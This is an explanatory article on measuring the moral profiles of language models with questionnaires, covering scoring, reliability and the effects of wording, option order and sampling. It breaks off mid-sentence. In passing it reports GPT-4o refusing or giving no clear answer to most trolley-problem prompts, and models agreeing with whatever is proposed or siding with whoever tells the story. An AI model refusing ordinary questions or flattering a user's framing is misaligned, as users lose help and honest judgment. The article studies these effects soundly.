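# Moral profiles of large language models: why questionnaires are unreliable and how the method of asking changes the result

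## What moral questionnaires measure and how language models take them

A moral profile is a set of scores showing how much weight a respondent gives to each of several moral concerns, such as care for the vulnerable or respect for authority. Psychologists have long used questionnaires to draw up such profiles of people. More recently, researchers have given these questionnaires to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and scored the answers with the usual key. Some have then read the scores as signs of a model's political leaning, or compared one company's model with another's.

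A moral questionnaire score depends on both the respondent and the way the questions are asked. The influence of the way of asking is called a method effect, and in language models it can be large. The same model can get a different profile when a researcher rewords the questions, reorders the options or asks for free text instead of a number. So the value of a profile depends on the questionnaire, the prompt, the answer format, and how the answers are sampled and scored.

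### Moral foundations theory

The questionnaires that researchers most often give to models come from moral foundations theory. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004 after reviewing evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology for the intuitions on which cultures build their moralities (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, 2023). They named five candidates. Care is concern about the suffering of others, and fairness is concern about just treatment. Loyalty is attachment to one's group, and authority is respect for the group's leaders and traditions. Purity is an aversion to bodily and spiritual contamination. Older papers call care "harm" and loyalty "in-group", and some call purity "sanctity".

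The theory became popular largely because it seemed to explain politics. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reported four studies in which liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. Researchers may therefore describe a language model with a flat profile as conservative.

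### From thirty answers to five numbers

The standard instrument is Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), or MFQ. It has 30 scored items in two halves, with three items per foundation in each half. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant 15 considerations, such as "whether or not someone suffered emotionally", are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). In the second half, they rate their agreement with 15 statements, such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two further items are used to detect respondents who are not paying attention, including one on whether being good at math matters to right and wrong.

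Scoring is simple arithmetic. Take an invented respondent who gives the three care considerations (emotional suffering, looking after the weak, cruelty) ratings of 5, 4 and 5. The same respondent gives 4 to the statement that compassion is the most crucial virtue, 4 to the one about hurting a defenseless animal, and 2 to the one that killing a human being can never be right. The six answers add up to 24, and 24 divided by 6 is 4.0. The other four foundations work the same way:

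| Foundation | Relevance answers | Agreement answers | Total (0–30) | Score (0–5) | Average US moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 2 | 24 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Fairness | 4, 4, 5 | 4, 3, 1 | 21 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Loyalty | 1, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 12 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Authority | 3, 2, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Purity | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 2 | 9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The last column converts the averages printed on the form to the 0–5 scale. The invented respondent scores higher than the moderate average on care and lower on loyalty and purity, which is the typical liberal pattern.

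If the respondent in the example had rated just two authority items one point higher, the authority score would have risen from 2.5 to 2.83, moving from slightly below the average for moderates to slightly above it. A higher rating on any scored item also always means more of the foundation, so a respondent who tends to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts forward will score high on all five foundations.

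Psychologists have found problems with the MFQ even when people take it. It has been used in many hundreds of studies, but according to *Remapping the foundations of morality* (2021), no one had yet produced a statistical model of its items that fitted the data well. Part of the problem is that half the items ask about relevance and half about agreement. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from 464,229 respondents and obtained a much better fit after allowing for this difference. People's answers therefore depend partly on the type of question, whichever foundation it measures, which is a method effect.

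### The MFQ-2, the vignettes and the values questionnaire

Atari and colleagues wrote a successor, the MFQ-2, with 36 new items. They dropped the relevance format because it lowered the consistency of the scales and confused some researchers. Instead of rating their agreement with statements, respondents now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). Critics had complained that the theory neglected equality, and the MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution). An MFQ-2 profile therefore has six scores on a different scale and can't be compared directly with a five-score profile from the older form.

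Both questionnaires cover abstract principles, whereas the Moral Foundations Vignettes describe specific cases. Each vignette describes, in 14 to 17 words, something the respondent might witness, such as a girl telling a boy that his older brother is much more attractive than he is. Respondents rate how wrong the behavior is on a five-point scale. The psychologists who developed the set wrote each vignette to violate only one foundation, and kept it only if at least 60% of test readers picked that foundation as the reason the act was wrong. They recommend a final set of 90, which also covers a sixth foundation, liberty. A respondent can hold a principle and still judge violations of it leniently, so vignette scores may differ from MFQ scores.

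The last instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), is based on a different theory, in which Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values, among them benevolence, power, tradition and self-direction. Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments* lists four questionnaires for measuring these values, three of which are versions of the PVQ. Each PVQ item is a short portrait of a person, and respondents say how similar that person is to themselves. For example, one portrait reproduced in *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* describes a man to whom thinking up new ideas is important. The 40-item version has three to six portraits per value and a six-point answer scale, according to *Value incoherence precedes value change*.

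Before computing PVQ value scores, the researcher subtracts the respondent's average answer over the whole questionnaire from each answer. The MFQ key has no such step. If someone's answers average 4.0 overall, 5.2 on the benevolence items and 2.1 on the power items, the centered scores are +1.2 and −1.9. Rating everything half a point higher would leave these scores unchanged, while the same shift on the MFQ would raise all five scores by half a point. Centering removes the effect of a general tendency to choose high numbers, but it also removes any information about how strongly the person cares about values overall.

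### How a model answers an item

A language model does not tick boxes. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of this research, write the calculation as

P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ)

where xₜ is the next token, x₍<ₜ₎ is all the text before it, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. Everything the researcher puts into the prompt is part of x₍<ₜ₎ and can change the probabilities.

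Researchers place each item in a prompt template, which usually also contains an instruction, the answer scale with its labels and a request for a single answer. When a person fills in the paper form, earlier answers can influence later ones. Many researchers prevent this with models by sending each item in a fresh prompt.

Suppose that after one such prompt the model gives a probability of 0.20 to "3", 0.55 to "4" and 0.25 to "5". The researcher can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, and get 4 every time. Or the program can draw a token at random according to the probabilities, so about a fifth of the answers will be 3 and a quarter will be 5. A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the draw is by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become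 roughly 0.10, 0.75 and 0.15. As T approaches 0, the draw approaches greedy decoding.

The researcher then extracts a number from the model's response. This is easy when the model returns only a digit and harder when it returns a paragraph or declines to answer. The researcher then combines the repeated answers to each item, usually by taking the mean or the most frequent answer. The choice matters when answers split. If a model answers 5 in 55% of runs and 0 in the other 45%, the most frequent answer is 5 and the mean is 2.75, and a reader can't tell from either number that the model gave opposite answers to the same question.

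The result also depends on what kind of model takes the test. A base model has learned only to predict text, and it may continue a questionnaire item with another item instead of answering it. Developers therefore train most public models further on examples of instructions with good responses, and often on human ratings of the model's output. This training, called instruction tuning in the broad sense, makes models answer in the requested format, but it can also change which answer is most probable. According to Ye and colleagues, most evaluation research studies tuned models because those are the ones people use.

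### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Psychologists check it in several ways:

- **Repeated testing:** a person's care score in March should be close to the same person's score in April, and a model's score in one batch of runs close to its score in the next.
- **Alternate forms:** two differently worded sets of fairness items should give the same fairness score. For a model, even the same items with the answer options in another order count as an alternate form.
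- **Internal consistency:** respondents who score high on one loyalty item should tend to score high on the other loyalty items.

The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σₓ²)

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of item i across respondents, and σₓ² is the variance of the total score. When the items rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1. When the items are uncorrelated, the two are equal, and alpha is 0.

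Adding items to a questionnaire raises alpha even when the correlations between items stay the same. If six items each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.25, the total has a variance of 6 + 30 × 0.25 = 13.5, so alpha is 1.2 × (1 − 6/13.5), or 0.67. With only three such items, alpha is 0.50.

By convention, psychologists want an alpha of at least 0.70. In a sample of 840 people from the United States and India, Atari and colleagues obtained 0.66 for care and 0.64 for fairness on the original MFQ, and between 0.78 and 0.86 for the other three foundations. The MFQ-2 did better. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) gives values of omega, a related coefficient, between 0.73 and 0.95 across 19 nations. For the 21-item PVQ, *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* reports alphas from 0.60 to 0.74, which is unsurprising for scales of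 two or three items.

These figures describe groups of people and do not apply to a model. Alpha can be calculated only when respondents differ from one another. One model with greedy decoding and a fixed prompt gives identical answers every time, so all the variances are zero and alpha is undefined. A researcher who wants an alpha for language models must choose whether to treat repeated runs, several models, or one model under many persona prompts (instructions to answer as a described person) as the respondents, and alpha measures something different in each case.

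Validity is how far a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. In people, for example, MFQ care scores rise with scores on empathy tests. Ecological validity is agreement with behavior in ordinary use, so a model with a high care score should, for example, give considerate advice when a distressed user asks for help.

A high alpha does not establish either kind. If each respondent gives the same number to all six care items, with some always answering 2 and others always 5, the items correlate perfectly and alpha is exactly 1, yet the answers may have nothing to do with care. A habit of agreeing or a preference for a particular digit would produce this pattern. Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of, can have a similar effect. Alpha shows that the items share some common cause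 but doesn't identify that cause. A test developer can raise alpha by writing six near-copies of one question, which makes the scale narrower and arguably worse.

A more basic question with language models is whether "fairness" or "loyalty" means the same thing when the respondent is a model. Ye and colleagues call this construct equivalence. The MFQ includes the statement "I am proud of my country's history" and a question about obeying a commanding officer. It is hard to say what a high rating on either would mean for a respondent with no country and no officer. The problem also arises between human populations. Atari and colleagues report that a 20-item version of the MFQ did not work the same way across 27 countries, and that Iranian and American scores on the full version are not directly comparable. A different analysis of the short version found a stable structure across societies,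 though Atari and colleagues criticize it for sorting all societies into two groups. If comparisons between nations are this uncertain, a comparison between a model and the average American needs at least as much justification.

### An early study: GPT-3 and PaLM

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, applied the whole procedure to two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-3 (in four versions) and Google's PaLM. Earlier work had applied the MFQ to Delphi, a system trained specifically for moral judgment.

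Their prompt listed the six answer labels and gave one example, the sentence "The sky is blue" with a label such as "very relevant". They asked each item 50 times, repeating the instructions each time and choosing the example's label at random. They took the most common answer to each item and scored it with the standard key. To compare a model with a group of people, they added up the absolute differences between the two sets of five scores.

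By this measure, DaVinci2, one of the larger GPT-3 versions, was 1.23 points away from conservative participants in an online study, 1.48 from moderates and 4.03 from liberals. Most of the other models were also closest to conservatives of one nationality or another. Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that the training data might have a slight conservative bias.

The distance between DaVinci2 and the liberals is substantial, but other placements depend on very small differences. PaLM was 0.900 from Korean conservatives and 0.933 from Korean moderates. DaVinci3, a version that OpenAI was believed to have trained with human feedback, was 1.817 from Korean moderates and 1.833 from Korean liberals. Changing the answer to a single item by one point can change such a distance by 0.17, which is several times the size of these gaps.

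To test stability, the researchers put 50 random dialogues from books in front of the questionnaire. They judged the resulting profiles relatively consistent, PaLM's more so than GPT-3's. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores hardly changed, while its care and authority scores varied more. In their appendix, though, the standard deviation of DaVinci2's answers to the first ten items ranged from 0.45 to 1.17 on the six-point scale. DaVinci3 gave the same answer every time to five of those items, but its standard deviation on the item about love for one's country was 1.44. Since they ran GPT-3 at temperature 0, which removes nearly all random sampling, most of this spread presumably came from the label attached to the sentence about the sky.

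The team also deliberately tried to change the profiles. Telling DaVinci2 that it was politically liberal moved its scores toward those of liberals, but telling it that it was conservative moved them further from those of the online conservatives (a distance of 2.44, up from 1.23). This was mainly because the model put less weight on fairness than real conservatives do. The researchers suggest that it had absorbed a caricature of conservatism.

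They then tested whether the moral scores were linked to behavior. DaVinci2 conversed with a fundraiser for Save the Children and could pledge between $10 and $250. With the prompt that most raised its loyalty score ("You would sacrifice yourself for your country"), it pledged $145 on average. With the prompt that most raised its care score ("You do not like to cause harm"), it pledged $88, slightly less than the $93 it pledged with no such prompt. When prompted to respond as a political conservative, it averaged $24 because it usually refused to donate.

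Abdulhai and colleagues took this as a sign that MFQ scores are related to behavior elsewhere. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the same sentence was in the prompt both times and could have changed the questionnaire answers and the donation separately. The donation amounts also don't fit the theory well. Loyalty is typically a conservative concern, yet the loyalty prompt raised donations and the conservative prompt cut them. The researchers call these results somewhat contradictory and their findings preliminary, and say more evidence is needed on whether models have consistent moral values.

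### Moral questionnaires in current research

The approach has spread widely since then. Coppolillo and Ferrara (2026) write in *MOSAIC* that existing studies of models' ethics rely "almost exclusively" on moral foundations theory. They had a reason to stress this because they were introducing a broader set of tests, but they cite several recent studies and benchmarks that use the theory.

An experiment by Ye and colleagues shows why a repeatable score may still be a poor one. They gave the MFQ-2 and eight other questionnaires five times each to three models from 2024 and 2025, at a temperature of 0.6. The MFQ-2 scores barely changed from run to run, with standard deviations of at most 1.4 points on the total score. Yet equality correlated negatively with egalitarianism on another of Schwartz's questionnaires, although both scales are supposed to measure support for equal rights. Care correlated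 positively with a preference for social dominance, the reverse of the pattern in people. Three models with nearly identical runs provide very few independent data points, so the exact correlations deserve little trust. Still, the scores were repeatable without showing convergent validity, and many studies report only repeatability. Ye and colleagues consider research that just administers a scale and reports the scores to be of limited scientific value, and ask for checks across different versions of the prompt.

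## How wording, option order and sampling change a model's answers

Random sampling, question wording and option order can each change a model's score. Each needs its own remedy, so researchers try to vary one while holding the others fixed.

### Random sampling

Researchers measure sampling variation by repeating an identical prompt. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) did this with four models, which judged who was at fault in 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. At a temperature of 0.4, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of the dilemmas, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6%.

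The remaining disagreement, which averages 8.3% across the four models, is the noise floor. A change to the prompt counts as having an effect only if it flips clearly more verdicts than this. Deleting a sentence, changing a trivial detail such as the weather or adding an irrelevant one flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repetition alone.

Averaging more runs reduces sampling error. If the answers to an item have a standard deviation of s, the mean of n independent runs has a standard error of s/√n. With a standard deviation of one point, the standard error is 0.2 points for 25 runs and 0.1 points for 100.

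Repeating a question many times on one day doesn't account for later changes to the system behind the model. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o the same yes/no question 1,000 times on March 5, 2026, and it answered yes 30.3% of the time. Nine days later, with the same prompt and the same dated version of the model, it answered yes to 14% of 100 requests. The standard error of that difference is about four points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Himmelreich suspects a change in the safety filters or other software around the model. OpenAI returns a code with each answer that might have shown whether this happened, but Himmelreich had not recorded it.

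### Question wording

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever and diverts it toward one person. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. In their prompt, they assumed the model knew the problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no answer.

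Himmelreich repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and three variants of the prompt. One swapped "Yes or No" for "No or Yes", one described the scenario in full, and one asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" These are the percentages of yes answers, from 100 requests each:

| Model | Original | "No or Yes" | Scenario described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
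| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |

With the original prompt, GPT-4o answered yes in 14% of cases and no in 17%. In the other 69% it refused or gave no clear answer. A researcher who looked only at the share of yes answers would conclude that the model opposes pulling the lever, when it had mostly not taken a position.

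Himmelreich attributes the refusals to safety training triggered by a request for advice. This can't be the whole explanation, because the variant with the full description replaced only the opening sentence and still got a yes every time. The two questions also differ slightly in meaning, since a person can think an act permissible without recommending it. In the footbridge dilemma, where stopping the trolley requires pushing someone off a bridge, GPT-4o-mini answered yes 92% of the time when the question was about permissibility and at most 7% of the time with the other wordings. GPT-4o never answered yes to pushing, whatever the wording, so the same model can be very sensitive to wording on one dilemma and hardly at all on another.

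Changing the point of view also changes verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had the forum posts rewritten in the third person, 27.3% of verdicts flipped, far above the noise floor. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited dilemmas and found that each kept its original moral conflict.

Changing the instructions had similar effects on 100 unedited posts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system message, which developers use for standing instructions, flipped 22.5%. Moving the instructions flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, even though it was the most consistent of the four models when the same prompt was repeated. Consistency across repeated runs is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to a different prompt.

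### The order and labels of the options

A model that always picks the first option in a list would score 0 on all five foundations of the MFQ if the options ran from 0 to 5, and 5 on all five if the researcher reversed the list. Its average of 2.5 would lie between the average US moderate's scores for purity (2.1) and authority (2.8). This would look like a moderate profile, even though the model expressed no moral view in either run.

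A weaker habit causes a distortion that is harder to notice. Suppose a model would rate care items 4 and loyalty items 2, but picks the first option a fifth of the time whatever the item. Its care score is then 3.2 with one order and 4.2 with the other, and its loyalty score is 1.6 and 2.6. The averages are 3.7 and 2.1. The direction of the order effect has canceled out, yet the gap between the two foundations has shrunk from 2.0 points to 1.6. In general,

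average score = (1 − q) × t + q × 2.5

where t is the rating the model would otherwise give and q is the share of answers that the habit determines. Averaging over both orders therefore leaves the profile flatter, and so more conservative-looking, than it should be.

In an early experiment, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, found that changing the prompt or the order of the options often changed a model's personality scores. They gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models a test with 60 questions for each of five traits. They used three prompts from earlier studies, one with lettered options, one with numbered options and one that asked for a number from 1 to 5. They also tried each prompt with the options or the scale reversed. The temperature was 0.01, so sampling had almost no effect. Of 30 comparisons between prompts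 or orders, ChatGPT's scores showed a statistically significant difference in 29, and each Llama model's scores did in 19 to 26.

ChatGPT's scores depended more on the prompt than on which trait the questions were about. Its scores on the five traits ranged from 3.72 to 4.57 with lettered options, from 3.08 to 3.32 with numbered options, and from 2.47 to 2.68 when the prompt only asked for a number.

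The order comparison that used the bare request is less certain, because the original and reversed scores for each trait add up to about 6 (2.57 and 3.60 for openness). This would happen if ChatGPT picked much the same numbers whichever end of the scale meant "agree", but also if the researchers had not converted the two scales to a common direction. The lettered options are safer evidence, and reversing their order lowered openness from 4.48 to 4.03.

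In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 17 models on 693 yes/no questions from 39 questionnaires. Some models did not reliably give valid answers. Adding one space after a colon in the prompt cut the share of valid answers from Falcon-7B, a small open model, from 100% to zero. Of the 15 models that usually gave valid answers, most kept the same answer on more than 70% of questions when the order of the options changed from "Yes or No" to "No or Yes".

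The models did worse when the researchers reversed the meaning of the statement, which should make a consistent respondent switch from yes to no. Ten of the 15 switched about half the time or less, no better than chance. A model that always says yes would pass the order test but fail this one, so a study that reports only the order test can mistake a habit of saying yes for a stable opinion. Only three models (Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) scored at least 60% on all the consistency tests. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that an anxiety questionnaire was acceptably reliable under rewording and shuffled options for six of 12 models.

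### Order effects in newer models

Order effects are still large in some small models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that flipping the response scale moved the mean answer of Phi-3-mini, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to a full point on the MFQ. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order and label effects in more recent models, except in gpt-5-mini, which leaned toward the last-listed option by up to 23.3 percentage points in yes/no questions but toward the first-listed option by up to 15.8 points when it restated its opinion openly. Applying a correction for one format to the other would therefore increase the bias.

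According to *GYROval* (2026), researchers have found in some experiments that a model's bias toward certain options comes mainly from their labels, such as the letter A, and in others that it comes mainly from their position in the list. The paper recommends shuffling the options, because telling a model that their order is random does not remove the bias.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes in ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million requests. The method starts from pairs of questions such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses a course of action when it has to say yes to endorse it, and p₋ the probability when it has to say no. Then

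z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

where z estimates the model's stance and b the pull of the answer word. A model firmly in favor has p₊ = p₋ = 1, so z = 1 and b = 0. A model that always says yes has p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, so z = 0 and b = 1. An undecided model has 0.5 for both, so z and b are both 0. The averaged stance is the same for the undecided model and the one that always says yes, and only b tells them apart.

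Huang also swapped the printed order of the options to separate the effects of word and position on the bias, b. With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a total bias of −0.91, where the largest possible size is 1. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the last option accounted for the other −0.21.

GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly unbiased in the same test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B, the model favored, by 0.42, the option that affirmed the question, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Swapping the order or the labels does not cancel such a tendency to agree, which would raise all five scores on the MFQ.

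All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one bias whose 95% interval excluded zero. Huang tested many bias components without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the small ones may be due to chance, but the largest are too big to be explained that way. Longer reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's total bias closer to zero by 0.70, but it did not remove every type of bias in every model. Newer models were not consistently less biased than older ones.

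### Telling indecision from inconsistency

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, developed measures for distinguishing a model that is undecided from one whose answer depends on the form of the question. Their starting point is a scenario x with two possible actions. A model can express the same choice in many ways, so they add up the probabilities of all the responses s that mean action a:

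p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x)

They then combine the results for different question forms z, each with a weight p(z):

p(a | Z(x)) = Σ p(a | z(x)) × p(z)

Here Z is the set of forms. The uncertainty of the combined choice is its entropy:

H = −Σ p(a | Z(x)) × log₂ p(a | Z(x))

With two actions, H is 0 if the model always chooses the same one, 1 if it splits evenly, and about 0.7 if it splits 80 to 20. Two further measures show where the uncertainty comes from. QF-E is the average of the entropies within each question form. QF-C, or question-form consistency, is

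QF-C = 1 − (1/|Z|) × Σ KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

where |Z| is the number of forms, p_z is the model's distribution over the actions for form z, and p̄ is the average distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If all forms have equal weight, the measures are linked by

H = QF-E + (1 − QF-C)

so the total uncertainty is the uncertainty within forms plus the disagreement between them. Two invented models, each asked in six forms with the order of the actions reversed in half of them, show the difference:

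| Model | Probability of action 1 | Average | H | QF-E | QF-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 in all six forms | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always picks the first option | 1 in three forms, 0 in three | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Scherrer and colleagues applied the measures to 28 models. They wrote 687 unambiguous scenarios, such as a driver who can either stop for a pedestrian or accelerate, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as a terminally ill mother who asks for help to die. They presented each scenario in six forms, combining three question templates with two orders of the actions. They sampled five responses to each form of the unambiguous scenarios and ten to each form of the ambiguous ones, at a temperature of 1.

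In the unambiguous scenarios, most models gave a high probability to the commonsense action, and in the ambiguous ones, most were uncertain. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, showed clear preferences even in the ambiguous ones, with an average entropy of 0.7. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 largely agreed with one another, with correlations of at least 0.75. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences produced this agreement.

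Several of the smallest models were uncertain even in the unambiguous scenarios, but for different reasons. Three small OpenAI models answered each form of the question confidently, but their answers changed with the template or the order of the options. The smallest models from Google and BigScience, an open research project, were consistent across forms but uncertain on each one.

Two decisions by the researchers affect these numbers. When a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in a given form, they entered a probability of 0.5, so a refusal can look like indecision. They also weighted every form equally, while acknowledging that other weights could lead to different conclusions. Weighting GPT-4o's four trolley results equally gives a yes rate of 57%, although none of the four prompts produced a rate close to that.

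### When a small change should matter

In the experiments so far the researchers tried to keep the meaning fixed and treated a changed answer as a sign of unreliability. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, instead made small changes to 30 moral scenarios that gave them a different meaning. They asked 374 people in the United States, and four models, to rate the original or the new version from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Three of the pairs show the pattern:

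| Change to the scenario | People's mean rating | GPT-4o-mini's mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 pairs, people's ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points between the old and new versions, while GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42. Even the ratings from Centaur, a model trained on millions of human responses from psychology experiments, changed by only 1.25. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.99, which would suggest excellent reliability if the versions were paraphrases. Schröder and colleagues argue that models respond more to similar wording than to meaning.

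Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, reply that many of the new versions were confusing, such as one in which a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten. Dillion also led the earlier study that supplied both teams' scenarios and whose conclusion Schröder and colleagues dispute. The new team asked 727 people to rate the scenarios for morality and clarity, and wrote 72 revisions that changed the meaning but still made sense. Four models' ratings of these revisions, including GPT-5's, correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals.

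The models' average error on the Schröder scenarios was 1.08 points larger for the new versions than for the old. Adjusting for how confusing people found the scenarios reduced the gap to 0.63. Also adjusting for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

Unclear items therefore probably explain much of the original result. They may not explain all of it, because with only 30 pairs the 95% interval for the remaining gap runs from −0.21 to 1.08. The scenario about rightfully convicted prisoners is also clear, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it almost the same as the original. Dillion and colleagues did not test changes in formatting or other surface features, so their results do not count against the experiments on option order.

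### Hard cases and unstable answers

There is other evidence that instability is concentrated in hard cases. In the Reddit dilemmas, verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time across all the edits, and verdicts that the other party was at fault only 8.9%. Huang describes the pattern with a formula:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here θ is the model's stance, measured separately with rating scales, and m is how far the question's form shifts the answer. The parameter s is how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If θ is 0, the two probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, a difference of 0.46. If θ is 0.8, they are 0.99 and 0.95, a difference of only 0.04.

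A test made up of clear cases can therefore make a biased model look robust. In Huang's data, GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, yet the answer word had almost no effect on its answers. Gemini 3 Flash also had a total bias near zero, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted formula revealed two large biases in opposite directions.

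Dropping ambiguous items would make scores steadier, but it isn't a good solution for moral profiles. The MFQ is meant to detect differences in how much people value things like authority and purity, and items that everyone answers the same way can't reveal those differences.

### What averaging over prompts removes

The usual alternative is to keep the difficult items and average over many prompts. How well this works depends on the kind of error. Suppose a researcher uses J wordings with K runs each, and every answer is the sum of the rating the researcher wants to know, a bias c that all the prompts share, an effect of the particular wording, and sampling noise. If the wording effects are independent and average out to zero, the variance of the mean is

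σ_w²/J + σ_e²/(JK)

where σ_w is the standard deviation of the wording effects and σ_e that of the noise. Let both be half a point. A hundred runs of one wording leave a standard error of 0.50, because more runs reduce only the second term. Ten runs of each of ten wordings cost the same and bring it down to 0.17.

The shared bias c does not appear in the formula, so adding prompts does not reduce it. A tendency to affirm whatever is proposed stays in the average if every wording is a request for agreement, and a tendency to refuse advice may stay in it if every wording begins with "Should I". According to *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a model can look robust to paraphrase and formatting while its moral stance still follows the positive or negative wording of the question. A researcher has to include reversed statements to cancel that effect. Reversing the option order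 also cancels position effects, though the scores still move toward the middle of the scale.

An average can also hide changes in individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a test of social bias in which a model could answer "unknown". Using one fixed arrangement of the options instead of all three changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, even though 7.8% of the items switched between "unknown" and another answer depending on the position of the options. Such switches can balance out over a large benchmark, but they may not over the six items that measure each MFQ foundation.

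Some developers have tried to train models to answer more consistently. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned to keep the same judgment when the order of the options changed. On a separate test that presented conflicts from both parties' perspectives, it still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before the training. It accepted the user's framing of a problem 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%.

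## Forced choices, neutral answers and free text

The MFQ's agreement scale has six points and no midpoint. A respondent who thinks the answer depends on the circumstances, or who sees good arguments on both sides, still has to choose between agreeing and disagreeing. Most people tick the nearest option. A language model can write anything in reply to the same item, and many models respond with a list of considerations or a statement that they have no opinions.

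Such a reply can't be scored, so researchers usually add a forced-choice prompt, which tells the model to pick one of the options. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) is typical. Models from six companies rated the Moral Foundations Vignettes from 0 to 4, and the prompt told them to select only one option and respond only with its code. Researchers can also list the options without requiring the model to pick one, or leave them out and score free text.

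### One statement in three formats

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared these formats using the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements. Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website then places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

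One of the statements is that sex outside marriage is usually immoral. The formats handle it as follows:

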